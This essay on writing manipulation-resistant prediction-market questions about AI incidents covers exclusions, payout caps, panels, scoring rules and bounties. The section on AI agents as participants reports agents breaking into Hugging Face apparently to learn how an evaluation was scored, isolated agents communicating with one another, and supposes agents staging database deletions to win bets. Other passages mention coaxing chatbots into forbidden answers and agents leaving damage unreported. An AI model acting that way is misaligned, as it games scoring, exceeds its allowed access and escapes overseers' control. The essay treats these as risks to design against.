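A well-timed purchase is a good reason to investigate, but it shouldn't meet this standard of proof on its own. Ledgerwood and colleagues explain that investigators usually compare suspicious trades with normal trading, but a short-lived contract on a unique event has little normal trading to compare against. Ledgerwood and colleagues also expect losing traders to make many mistaken claims of rigging.

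The terms should say that the panel's decision binds the operator. In 2024, UMA voters voted on whether Barron Trump was involved in launching a cryptocurrency token. DL News reported that they applied a "preponderance of evidence" standard, or "more likely than not", to the evidence available on a set date, and decided that he was not. Polymarket then publicly called the resolution wrong, as The Block's *Polymarket contradicts UMA’s resolution on Barron Trump's involvement with DJT token* describes, so the procedure had ended without participants learning whose decision was final.

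With fixed dates, the operator no longer needs the draft clauses' refund for cases it can't decide in time. The panel should instead rule on whatever evidence it has on 30 May. If the evidence of provocation is evenly balanced, the objection fails, because the objector has the burden of proof. The operator can keep the refund for rare cases where someone outside the dispute, such as a court, blocks access to the logs.

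The published reasons should describe the evidence, name the panel members and record any dissent, but leave out details that would help someone attack the company. Journalists could check UMA's voters for conflicts because both the votes and the bets are on public blockchains. A panel that meets in private leaves no such public record, so outsiders will depend on its published reasons to spot a bad decision.

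## Limiting who takes part, what they can win, and how they are paid

Even a careful panel with good logs will miss some provoked deletions, so the operator can also make cheating less attractive in advance by deciding who may bet, how much one person can win and when winnings are paid.

### Who to keep out

The first people to exclude are those with unusual power over the outcome or the ruling. For the coding-agent question, these are the staff of companies that make coding agents, the testers those companies hire, the panel members, and anyone who writes or edits the resolution source. A ban on the source's staff would have covered the think-tank employee who allegedly altered the map of Myrnohrad.

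Kalshi already forbids people from trading a contract if they have direct or indirect influence over its outcome. A client alert from the law firm Willkie, *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (2026), describes how the exchange used this rule against a political candidate. In May 2025, videos on social media showed him apparently betting on his own candidacy. Kalshi contacted him the same day, and he admitted knowing that the trades broke the rules. The exchange took back $246.36, fined him $2,000 and suspended him for five years. GBH (2026) identifies him as Kyle Langford, a long-shot Republican in the race for governor of California, but reports a fine of $1,000.

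Langford had bet on himself to win, so the bet gave him no reason to lose on purpose. The rule applied anyway, and Kalshi only had to establish who he was and that he had traded. An operator should ban a developer's engineers from holding either Yes or No contracts, because an engineer with No contracts can profit by hiding an incident.

In Kalshi's other case, an editor for the entertainer MrBeast's YouTube channel was punished for trading on his knowledge of what would appear in its videos, not for influencing the outcome. Kalshi took back $5,397.58, fined him $15,000 and suspended him for two years. A fine that size makes such trading unprofitable on average only if the chance of getting caught is above about 26%.

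According to Willkie, neither the statute nor the CFTC's rules specifically forbid trading on an outcome the trader can influence. The CFTC said only that Langford's conduct might violate its broader bans on manipulation and fraud. Operators can therefore write stricter rules than the law requires, but a CFTC-regulated exchange must then enforce them.

Kalshi's rule, taken literally, would exclude almost everyone from the coding-agent question, because anyone who can rent a server can influence the outcome. The operator should instead list the jobs that disqualify people and forbid participants from causing an incident while they have a stake.

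These exclusions deprive the market of information. An engineer who sees every failed task at a developer knows more about the organic probability than most outsiders do. Kalshi's head of enforcement told GBH that candidates can follow the market's forecast but shouldn't trade on it. An operator could also ask developers' staff for unpaid forecasts and publish them beside the price. Some would understate the risk from their own product, but traders could allow for that. The case for exclusion is also weaker when a question counts incidents across the whole industry and requires unrelated victims, because one engineer usually has little effect on the total.

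Every participant should also declare their employer, any testing work, and any related contracts or shares they hold elsewhere. A cheat will lie, but a false declaration is much easier to prove than a motive. Identity checks make the ban harder to evade because an excluded engineer can't open a second account under another name, though a relative could still open one.

### Cap the payout, not the stake

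A $100 limit on each person's stake still allows a large profit when contracts are cheap. At a fixed price of 5 cents, $100 buys 2,000 Yes contracts, which make a profit of $1,900 if the question resolves Yes. On an automated market maker with *b* at $1,000, where buying raises the price, $100 spent from a starting price of 5 cents buys about 1,132 contracts and could make about $1,032. At a fixed price of 50 cents, $100 could make only $100. Baseball's $200 limit on stakes works better because bets on a single pitch pay roughly even money.

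The operator should limit how many contracts each participant can hold, since each contract pays at most $1. With a cap of 500, a participant who buys at 5 cents can make at most $475, which is less than the $850 it costs the shell company's owner to stage a deletion.

A second account raises the possible profit to $950, which covers the $850. If friends charge $200 each for the use of their accounts, the owner needs three accounts, including their own, and makes $175 after paying everyone. With a cap of 200 contracts, each extra account would bring in at most $190 and cost $200, so borrowing accounts would lose money. The cap should be low enough that an extra account costs more than it can earn. On a platform without identity checks, new accounts cost almost nothing, so people can get around any useful cap by opening more of them.

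A participant can also get around a cap on each question by trading on several linked ones. One deletion might settle a question about coding agents in general, another about the product, and a third about whether its maker will have to apologise. A participant with 500 contracts on each would have 1,500 that depend on one event. The operator should cap the total a participant can receive from a single incident across all questions.

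Low caps also make the price slower to reflect what people know. Huang and Shoham proposed limiting trades to reduce manipulation, but Di, Dimitrov and He warn in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (2019) that such limits can stop traders from revealing all their information. With *b* at $1,000 and a cap of 500 contracts, a trader who knows that the chance is 30% can move the price only from 5 cents to 8. Moving it to 30 cents would take five such traders, or 11 if the cap were 200.

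### Holding the money back

Withholding winnings is much easier than recovering them. *Kalshi Banned A Politician Who Bet On Himself* quotes the exchange's statement that it froze both traders' accounts and that neither had withdrawn any profit. If they had, Kalshi might have had to sue for the money.

An operator could pay most of the winnings after the ruling and hold back part of any large sum for six months. At 4% interest, an honest participant would lose about $10 by waiting that long for $475. The delay helps only if new evidence appears in the meantime, as it might when an affected company finishes its own investigation.

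The terms should also let the operator claw back winnings later, and should specify who receives the money. If the money goes to holders of No, they have a reason to keep making accusations after the ruling. Kalshi said it would donate its fines to a non-profit, which avoids this problem.

A deposit that cheaters forfeit lets the operator penalize them without a lawsuit, but it may have to be large. Suppose a participant buys 500 contracts for $25, can reliably get a forbidden answer from a chatbot for $30, and has a 20% chance of getting caught and losing both the stake and the deposit. The deposit must exceed $1,725 to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the operator wrongly punishes 1% of honest participants, a deposit that size costs each honest participant about $17 on average, while one who buys the same contracts and correctly estimates a 10% chance that they pay out expects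 to make only $25 before that loss. Using one deposit for all of a participant's questions ties up less money, but it doesn't remove the risk of losing it unfairly.

### Payment rules that never reward harm

In principle, an operator could choose payments under which nobody does better when the incident happens. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, worked out which rules have this property. In their model, a "principal" wants forecasts and prefers some outcomes to others. Several "agents" (human or otherwise) have information about the outcome and can act to change it. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, explain that each agent forecasts only once, so no agent has a reason to bluff and trade again later.

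Shi and colleagues call a payment rule "principal-aligned" if it never gives an agent a reason to do something that harms the principal on average. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, reward honesty, and Shi and colleagues identify all those that are also principal-aligned.

For an incident question, the principal is the operator, who prefers No. Let pay(Yes, *p*) be what a participant who forecasts *p* receives if the incident happens, and pay(No, *p*) what they receive if it doesn't. The condition is then

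pay(No, *p*) ≥ pay(Yes, *p*) for every forecast *p*.

If a participant raises the true chance of the incident by one percentage point, their expected payment changes by 1% of the difference pay(Yes, *p*) − pay(No, *p*). The condition ensures that raising the chance never increases their expected payment.

An ordinary market violates the condition. Suppose each participant can replace the current forecast with a new one, and the operator pays $100 times the improvement in the Brier score. If a participant raises the forecast from 5% to 100% and deletes a database, the score improves from 0.9025 to 0 and the participant earns $90.25. Without the deletion, the score would worsen from 0.0025 to 1 and the participant would lose $99.75. Deleting the database therefore makes the participant $190 better off.

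Suppose the operator also pays every participant a $190 bonus if the question resolves No. The participant who forecast 100% then gets $90.25 either way, so they gain nothing by causing the deletion, and anyone with a lower forecast earns more if the question resolves No. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so an honest forecast still has the highest expected payment. Someone who agrees with the 5% and leaves it unchanged expects to receive $180.50, twice what a participant can make by causing the deletion.

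The bonuses are expensive because each participant could cause the incident alone, so each needs a full bonus. If 1,000 people shared a single $190 bonus, each would get 19 cents, and any one of them could still make about $90 by deleting a database. Paying all 1,000 in full costs about $190,000 if the forecast stays near 5% and no incident occurs. Without bonuses, this market costs the operator at most $90.25, however many people take part, because each participant is paid only for improving on the previous forecast.

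Shi and colleagues proved that this problem is general. In the worst case, a principal-aligned mechanism with *n* agents costs on the order of *n* times as much as one that isn't aligned. They found a similar result when the principal's preferences are uncertain or the agents' actions are restricted.

The operator could save money by shrinking every payment to a few cents, but nobody would bother to research the question. To rule this out, Shi and colleagues define a minimum incentive *c*, whose definition they corrected in an erratum. A scoring rule provides this incentive if an agent who always gives the same answer can't be sure of getting within *c* of the best expected payment.

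The bonus has other drawbacks on an open platform. It works like 190 free No contracts, so people would open accounts just to collect it. It would give every participant, including any who work for the affected company, a reason to keep an incident quiet. It also wouldn't deter someone with a large enough Yes bet on another platform. But for a panel of five known people, the bonuses would cost only about $950.

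Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, applied a related condition to just two people, a worker and a manager who forecast when the worker will finish a task. One scoring formula that fits their conditions, for a task that takes less than ten days, is

score = 2*xf* − *f*² − 20*x*,

where *f* is the forecast and *x* is the actual number of days. For any given belief about *x*, the best forecast is its average. But finishing late always lowers the score. After a forecast of five days, for example, each day of delay costs ten points. A small panel forecasting a count of incidents could use a similar formula, with incidents in place of days and a suitable upper limit.

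### When the forecast itself changes the outcome

More recent research mostly concerns forecasts that influence events because people react to them. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a newspaper whose prediction of a bank run affects whether readers withdraw their money. When a forecast can affect the outcome in this way, ordinary scoring rules generally reward inaccurate forecasts. For yes/no questions where the forecast has only limited influence, special scoring rules can make the best-paid forecast as close to accurate as desired.

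That doesn't help with provocation, because someone who forecasts 100% and then deletes a database has made a perfectly accurate forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues distinguish their problem from the one Shi, Conitzer and Guo studied, in which people manipulate the world after forecasting.

The operator could also ask for conditional forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a prediction of many Covid-19 cases that leads a government to impose social distancing, which then prevents those cases. A forecaster can avoid this problem by giving one forecast for the case where the government acts and another for the case where it doesn't. The method works if the condition covers every way the forecast can affect the outcome. When a participant provokes an incident, the forecast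 affects the outcome through the participant's own act, so the operator would have to ask for the chance of a deletion given that no participant causes one. This condition amounts to an exclusion clause, so the operator would still have to find out who caused the deletion.

Paying forecasters for beating one another doesn't remove the incentive to cause an incident either. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that such zero-sum payments can remove the incentive to mislead a decision-maker who chooses an action based on the forecasts. But a participant who can delete a database can still beat the other forecasters by predicting the deletion and then carrying it out.

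Di and colleagues model a case closer to direct action, in which two employees trade on whether a project will succeed and choose each week how hard to work on it. If hard work has a drawback or reward of its own, and its size falls within a certain range, both employees forecast honestly and work as they would have without the market. If it has neither, they may slack off and misreport. This supports the cost test, since the market does no harm when people have strong enough outside reasons to act as they would without it, but the shell company's owner has few such reasons.

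### Panels and points

An operator who doesn't need a market price could pay each member of a small expert panel a flat fee, so that their pay doesn't depend on whether the incident happens. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models a forecaster who receives a constant payment but risks a penalty if an audit finds a dishonest forecast. In this model, an honest forecast is the best choice because the forecaster can affect only the expected penalty. Under strictly proper scoring rules, however, no penalty makes a fully honest forecast the best choice, except in special cases such as a true chance of 50%.

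Chan's audit is more likely to catch forecasters whose forecasts are further from the true probability. Nobody knows the true probability of a deletion, so a real audit would have to examine the expert's reasoning and notes. A flat fee also gives experts less reason to work hard on a difficult question, and it doesn't stop them from betting elsewhere.

Replacing money with points still leaves forecasters with an incentive to win. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes forecasters who spend long, mostly unpaid hours on forecasting sites and care deeply about their scores. One, in the top 1% on the site CSET-Foretell, commented on a question about a US antitrust suit against big technology companies: "If this question resolves positively I will get a lot of points". He added that a No would probably take five years, and that he wouldn't care about his score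 by then.

This forecaster didn't try to cause a lawsuit. But someone willing to distort a forecast for points might also spend an evening trying to get a forbidden answer from a chatbot, particularly if a high rank leads to paid work. The operator can exclude questions about easily provoked incidents from the rankings, but participants will then forecast those questions less carefully.

### Paying for failures openly

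A bounty gives people who are good at making AI systems fail a legitimate way to earn money from that skill, without having to pretend that the failures were accidents. The developer or operator pays a fixed sum for each new fault that someone reports privately, with enough detail to reproduce it.

A bounty draws effort away from the market if it pays more than provoking the incident would. With a cap of 500 contracts and Yes at 5 cents, provoking the incident earns at most $475, so a $500 bounty is more attractive even to someone certain to escape detection. In the earlier market without a cap, where provoking it could earn up to $2,996, the bounty would have to be about six times as large.

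Bounties help most with questions about forbidden answers and hidden instructions, where participants have to discover a fault before they can cause the failure. They will not tempt the owner of the shell company, who has no fault to report.

A participant could try to collect both the bounty and a payout on the question by buying Yes, reporting the fault and then publicising the same failure to settle the question. The question should exclude failures produced for a bounty claim, and the bounty's terms should bar payment to anyone who holds contracts on the question. A dishonest researcher might still claim the bounty and then use the fault against a stranger's database before the developer fixes it. Paying part of the bounty only after the fix, and only if nobody has exploited the fault before then, makes this less attractive.

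Participants who find a fault by honest means also have a reason to keep quiet about it. Suppose someone holds 500 Yes contracts at a price of 30 cents, and fixing the fault would cut the price to 5 cents. Reporting it would cost them $125, so the bounty has to be larger than that. They would also have to sell their contracts before claiming the bounty, and the operator should forbid them to sell while they know of an unreported fault. Otherwise they could sell to people who don't know a fix is coming.

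A bounty also provides information that the market can't. If a well-publicised offer of $5,000 for producing a particular fault goes unclaimed for months, outsiders probably find that fault hard to produce. The unclaimed offer is only weak evidence of how often the product fails in ordinary use.

### AI agents as participants

An AI agent that can only read and submit forecasts has no direct way to cause an incident. One that can also browse the web, run code and spend money could stage a deletion by itself. It could also search all the open questions for the cheapest ones to settle. If it found 20 that cost $30 each to settle and paid $475 each, it would make $8,900 before the cost of searching. A cap on each question isn't enough against such a participant, so the operator should also limit each participant's total winnings across all incident questions.

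An agent may cheat without its owner asking it to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and reported in August 2026 that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. They weren't forecasting, and the finding doesn't show that an agent would cause an incident to improve a forecast. But it gives operators reason not to assume that an agent will leave the scoring alone just because nobody told it to interfere. METR also found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, so agents with separate accounts may not be independent participants.

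The simplest rule is to require each agent to have a named human or corporate owner, and to apply one cap to the combined holdings of all an owner's agents. The owner should put up the deposit and forfeit it if an agent provokes an incident, whether or not the owner knew. The exclusion clause should cover agents' acts on the same terms, since the owner collects the winnings. Owners should keep full records of what their agents did. While an agent has an open forecast, its owner should preferably remove any of its tools that could cause an incident.

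If a developer trains an agent by rewarding its forecasting score, and the agent once gets a high score by causing the event, training will make it more likely to do so again. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss training methods that give a model no credit for changing the outcome through its forecast, but these methods don't address what the model does with other tools. Developers can avoid the problem by training only on questions whose outcomes the agent cannot influence.

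### What trading records can show

Surveillance works best against people who cheat repeatedly. The law firm Katten reports that Kalshi noticed the video editor because of his "near-perfect trading success on markets with low odds". If the prices are right, someone who buys Yes at 10 cents on five unrelated questions should win all five only one time in 100,000. But a single win at 5 cents happens by luck one time in 20, so a participant who provokes one incident leaves no such pattern, and if that incident is a deletion that settles the question, all the honest holders of Yes win as well.

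Trading records can also reveal careless attempts to evade a cap. Several accounts may share a payment card, device or internet address, or buy the same contracts within seconds of each other. A new account that buys up to the limit on one obscure question the day before the incident is also worth checking. But a cheat can buy slowly over several months, use a friend with their own card, or bet on another platform. Langford was unusually easy to catch because he had advertised his bet online. Gizmodo doubted that exchanges could trace less obvious insiders, such as a Super Bowl performer who knows which song will come first. It also compared the CFTC's budget of about $400 million with the $1 billion traded on Kalshi on the Super Bowl alone.

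Exchanges may also lack a strong financial reason to look hard for manipulation. In a theoretical model that accompanies their bitcoin study, Dai and colleagues found that the prediction market's market maker loses nothing to the manipulator. Ordinary buyers of the contract bear the loss, and some of the money they lose goes to the market maker. By contrast, an operator who subsidises an automated market maker pays some of the cheat's winnings itself.

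Even good surveillance shows only who bet and when. To find out who caused a deletion, the panel has to compare the betting records with the cloud provider's logs and bills. If the card that paid for the server also funded an account holding many Yes contracts, that links the incident to someone who stood to gain from it.

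## One question rewritten from first draft to final text

The first draft of the coding-agent question was "Will an AI coding agent delete a company's production database before 31 March 2027?" Even if nobody cheats, this wording is faulty because it has no opening date, so press coverage of PocketOS in April 2026 already answers it. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* had the same gap, and a trader had to ask whether events from before the market opened would count. "Before 31 March" also leaves out the 31st. A disagreement on CNBC about Tesla shares prompted Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to publish "What's a month?", a guide to exact wording, in August 2025.

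### Whether to ask it at all

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a test for this. The writer imagines stakes high enough to make someone interfere in the real world, and normally drops the question if that interference would be inherently illegal or harmful. Moderators can make exceptions for forecasts of wide public interest.

The draft does surprisingly well on this test, because the cheapest way to interfere is to wipe an empty database, which hurts only the people on the other side of the bet. A stricter question does worse, because once the terms require real customers and a real loss, a cheat has to hurt someone outside the bet. The operator therefore needs the public-interest exception to run the stricter question, and should use it only if cheating would cost far more than it could win.

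The question is of public interest because nobody has a reliable count. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the security firm Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) found 188 reported cases up to May 2026 in which an AI system did harm without an attacker. They classed 65 as deletions, though a chart on the same page shows 69. Only 27 cases came from January to November 2025, and the number jumped after that. Channel Dive reports that another vendor, StackGen, counted at least nine cases since 2025 in which agents wiped data, databases or live systems.

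### Gain, cost and threshold

Cyera's figures imply up to 28 deletions a quarter since December 2025, but these include wiped files and code histories. If about one in nine would meet strict terms, the expected number for the first quarter of 2027 is three. StackGen's count suggests fewer than two. If the expected number is three, the chance of at least one is 95%, so a yes/no question about the first deletion is hardly worth asking.

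Raising the threshold doesn't fix the question. If one participant could provoke two deletions, the earlier method sets the threshold two above a count that organic incidents rarely reach. That makes it nine, which organic incidents would reach about 0.4% of the time. The final version therefore pays 10 cents per company, up to $1, so a price of 30 cents means traders expect about three companies.

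The table shows how each change affects the case of one provoked deletion. It assumes an automated market maker with *b* set to $1,000 and a cheat who acts at the best moment, the last day of a quarter with no deletions so far. That would happen about 5% of the time. The costs are also assumed, and they include expected penalties.

| Version | Cheapest way to add a deletion | Cost | Most that one purchase could earn on average |
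|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, with an opening date | Sham company | $850 | $3,418 |
| Pay 10 cents per company | Sham company | $850 | $260 |
| Add an exclusion clause that catches 40% of provoked deletions | Sham company | $850 | $128 |
| Require a log and a customer's statement | Paid owner of a failing business | $1,200 | $128 |
| Cap each participant at 2,000 contracts | Paid owner of a failing business | $1,200 | $106 |

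Changing the payment removes most of the incentive to stage deletions. The other changes matter because a cheat may be able to buy from other traders as well as the market maker, and because staged deletions would distort the count even if the cheat lost money on them.

### Exclusions, evidence and limits

The conditions need to define loss carefully. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes deletions at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, and in all three cases somebody recovered the data. A clause requiring permanent loss might have missed all three, so the final text also accepts 12 hours without service. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) has a helpful rule that harm is "realized" only when a real party suffered a real consequence, so a demonstration on a live product isn't enough.

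The text should also avoid asking whether the model was at fault. Some options in Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* required direct attribution to "misaligned agent behavior", and a trader objected that nothing would ever meet that standard. It is easier to find out whether anyone asked for the deletion. Even everyday words need definitions. Steptoe describes how Polymarket decided that Cardi B "performed" at the Super Bowl by dancing and mouthing lyrics, while Kalshi read its own terms more conservatively.

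An agent's own report of damage it caused is poor evidence. Kaya and colleagues ran 9,468 trials in which small models were given database tasks containing hazards. In at least a fifth of the trials that caused damage, the agent's report was missing or useless, usually because the agent ran out of turns before writing one. A press report is not much better evidence. One Kalshi contract template settles on whether at least one named news source has reported a claim as confirmed, so a staged deletion would need to fool only one newsroom.

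Under the final text, a sham company needs a customer willing to lie, which raises its cost to $2,600. Paying the owner of a failing business with real customers is then cheaper than setting up a sham. The table lists assumed costs of $1,000 for the owner's payment and $200 for the risk of penalties.

The terms also need separate dates for the deletion and the evidence. Polymarket's question on Strategy's bitcoin sale lacked them, and Yes fell from 81% to almost nothing after Polymarket added its note on confirmation, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*.

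The coding-agent question has a cap of 2,000 contracts, while Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, a contract on whether a leading AI laboratory will pause work for safety reasons, has a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per member. At that 2,000-contract cap, one extra deletion adds at most $200. Like Kalshi's *Source Agency Trading Prohibitions*, the final text excludes the source's employees and people with inside information. It lists disqualifying jobs instead of banning anyone able to influence the outcome, as Kalshi does.

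### The final text

> **How many companies will lose a production database to an AI coding agent, without anyone asking it to delete the data, from 1 January to 31 March 2027?** A Yes contract pays 10 cents for each qualifying company, up to $1, and a No contract pays the rest of the dollar. A company qualifies if (1) an AI coding agent deleted most or all of a database that the company used to serve customers, between 00:00 on 1 January and 23:59 on 31 March 2027 (all times are UTC); (2) the company had at least three paying customers on 1 December 2026, a month before the operator published this question; (3) nobody with authority over the database asked the agent to delete it; and (4) as a result of the deletion, paying customers permanently lost data or could not use the service for at least 12 hours. Giving an agent broad permissions, keeping no backups, or approving a command without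 realising what it would delete does not count as asking. An "AI coding agent" is software in which a language model writes and runs commands, so code that the agent wrote but a person ran does not count. Companies count as one if they share an owner, director or database administrator, or if they lost databases through the same faulty update or the same attack. A deletion during a test counts only if it reached a database outside the test. A deletion does not count if it would not have happened without an act by someone who stood to gain from a higher count, on this or any other platform, or by any person or AI agent they asked, paid or encouraged. It still counts if that person held contracts but did nothing to cause it. By 23:59 on 30 April 2027, the operator must receive both (a) a log, direct from the cloud provider or the agent's developer, showing the deletion and its time, and (b)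 a signed statement from an affected customer who holds no contracts, with proof of a payment made by 1 December 2026. Press reports and incident databases are not evidence, though people may use them to find cases. The operator will not review incomplete claims. It will publish a summary of each complete claim within two days and ask the companies involved to preserve their logs. Anyone may object by 7 May. An objector who alleges provocation must describe the act, connect it to someone with a stake, disclose their own contracts and pay a $100 deposit. The company and anyone accused may reply by 17 May. Three panelists, who hold no contracts and receive a fixed fee, will decide by 30 May whether the exclusion more likely than not applies. If the evidence is even, the deletion counts. The panel will publish its reasons, and its decision binds the operator. An objector who knowingly lied loses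 the deposit and all winnings on this question. Participants must prove their identity. Staff, contractors and testers of companies that make coding agents or host databases may not take part, nor may the operator's staff, the panelists or anyone who knows of an unreported deletion. An AI agent must have a named owner, shares that owner's limit and must not cause a deletion. Each participant may hold up to 2,000 contracts on this question, and may gain no more than $200 from any one deletion across all the operator's questions. Trading ends at 23:59 on 31 March. The operator will pay by 5 June, but will hold half of any sum above $500 until 30 November. It will reclaim the winnings of anyone who provoked a deletion and give them to charity. If a court order prevents the panel from seeing the logs it needs, the operator will return all stakes. It will not change these terms after trading opens.

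### Five attempts to beat it

A sham company costs its owner $2,600 under these terms. If the panel catches 40% of such attempts, each deletion that counts costs about $4,300 on average and earns at most $200 per account. Someone could still distort the count this way, but only if they were willing to lose money.

Paying a third party is cheaper, at about $2,000 per deletion that counts. A ring with 15 accounts, 14 of them borrowed for $200 each, and five paid owners would make only about $200 on average, even if other traders sold it 30,000 Yes contracts at a fair price and none of the 19 accomplices talked. Someone who expected to make $4,000 from a fall in the developer's share price could afford to pay an owner without betting on this question.

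Under the final text, flooding the database with submissions does not raise the count. Someone who sends the operator 200 links wastes only a little of its time. Flooding would have been a danger if the question counted entries, because the AI Incident Database accepts "variants" of known incidents that nobody has reported elsewhere, according to *Incident 1469*, its entry on PocketOS. Kumar and colleagues had to merge 115 duplicates when they reduced 602 candidate records to 487.

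A developer who conceals incidents will often succeed, and risks only exposure. The cloud provider's log could also be used to prove an incident, but one company may supply both the agent and the hosting, as Replit did in Lemkin's case. The cap limits an employee secretly betting on No through a friend to $200 per hidden deletion, but it doesn't reduce the developer's desire to protect its reputation.

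A No holder who gets a genuine deletion excluded also gains at most $200. With a count of three, a holder of 2,000 No contracts risks $1,400 in winnings and the $100 deposit. Lying therefore loses money on average if the panel exposes more than two false accusations for every 15 it believes. The holder can reduce the risk to $100 by asking a friend with no contracts to object instead. If the panel believes one such accusation in ten and exposes fewer than one in five, lying is still profitable, but the average gain is never more than about $20.

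### What the safer question misses

PocketOS had a 30-hour outage, so it would probably have counted under terms like these if a customer had signed a statement and the hosting company had supplied the log. Lemkin's case probably would not have counted, because Fortune reported that he recovered the data manually, and nobody reported that paying customers lost service for 12 hours. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, July 2026) describes Claude Opus 5 confusing a live environment with a test one and destroying a database that backups only partly restored. That case would count only if the developer had a company with paying customers.

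Other losses fall outside the question because the agent didn't delete a database. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reported the loss of the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a developer's account of losing files to Claude Code. Halamish and Tokarev also mention a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business after an agent deleted and recreated part of a live environment. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files and found that 39% involved deletion.

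A reader who sees the first draft at 95 cents learns only that the press will probably report a deletion somewhere, accidental or deliberate. At 30 cents, the final version gives an expected count of about three documented cases and leaves little room to profit from cheating. The real number may still be far higher. If 60% of otherwise eligible companies never produce the evidence, three documented cases correspond to about seven and a half real ones. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls a question "misaligned" when its literal wording diverges from its intent, but accepts a proxy that gives substantial information about what the writer cares about. The final count is a reasonable proxy for changes in the number of serious deletions if people document a fairly steady share of them.

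The operator could make the question harder to manipulate by requiring a more serious incident. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* requires a company worth over $10 billion, and one way to qualify is a loss of over $1 billion. Almost nobody could fake that, but a threshold this high would exclude every deletion described above.

Making the question safer also costs money. If Yes opens at 30 cents, the operator could lose $1,204 through the market maker, and a dispute could cost another $1,500 in panel fees. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, so a volunteer site would probably reject this one.

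### A question about what a chatbot will say

Suppose someone proposes the question "Will a named chatbot praise a terrorist attack before 31 March 2027?" If a participant can get the chatbot to do this for $30 and make up to $2,996, the operator should refuse the question. Tighter wording helps a little. For example, Manifold's list of 2025 incidents counted attacks through hidden or deceptive prompts only if they affected other users. This rule excludes private screenshots, but a participant could still recruit another user.

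The operator can replace the question with a test whose size and date participants can't change:

> **How many of 2,000 answers from this chatbot will praise a terrorist attack in a test on 15 March 2027?**
>
> An independent laboratory will write 200 prompts and, before trading opens, publish a digital fingerprint that lets anyone check later that the prompts have not changed. On 15 March it will send each prompt to the chatbot's public version ten times, in a new conversation each time and with default settings. Two reviewers will judge every answer against published examples, and a third will settle disagreements. No reviewer, and nobody at the laboratory or the developer, may hold contracts. Each Yes contract pays 1 cent per answer that praises an attack, up to $1. Answers from outside the test do not count. The laboratory will publish the prompts and answers with the result. If it cannot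 complete the test by 31 March, the operator will return all stakes.

A participant could now get a thousand forbidden answers without changing the count. The developer could still change it by recognising the laboratory's accounts or tightening its filters for a day, and a leak of the prompts would make this easier. The result also covers only those 200 prompts, so it may differ greatly from the rate in ordinary use.

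Kaya and colleagues' study shows that this kind of test is practical for coding agents too. They fixed the tasks and trial counts in advance. Under default settings, agents lost protected data in 3.0% to 16.8% of trials, depending on the model. But in 215 of the 392 trials with a loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of one table, so an operator has to decide before the test whether that counts.

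### Checklist for an incident question

Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* includes whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria. For an incident question, the operator should also check the following:

1. **Harm.** Could trying to win the bet lead someone to cause grave harm? If so, refuse the question.
2. **Cost.** What would the incident cost the person who could cause it most cheaply, including expected penalties and after subtracting outside rewards?
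3. **Gain.** What could that person win at the lowest plausible price, across every platform? If it exceeds the cost, change the payment, lower the stakes or refuse.
4. **Fixed test.** Would a measured rate answer the question better?
5. **Threshold.** How much does one more incident change the payment, especially on the last day?
6. **Known cases.** Which real incidents would the terms count, and has one already settled the question?
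7. **Exclusions.** Do they cover paid helpers, AI agents and bets elsewhere, while still counting accidents that befall people who happen to hold contracts?
8. **Title.** Would someone who read only the title expect the same result?
9. **Evidence.** Could one interested person supply all of it, or withhold all of it?
10. **Dates.** Do the terms give a time zone and separate deadlines for the incident, the evidence and the ruling?
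11. **Ruling.** Who decides, what do they stand to gain, and who has to prove what?
12. **Limits.** Does an extra account cost more than it could earn, and can the operator withhold a cheat's winnings?
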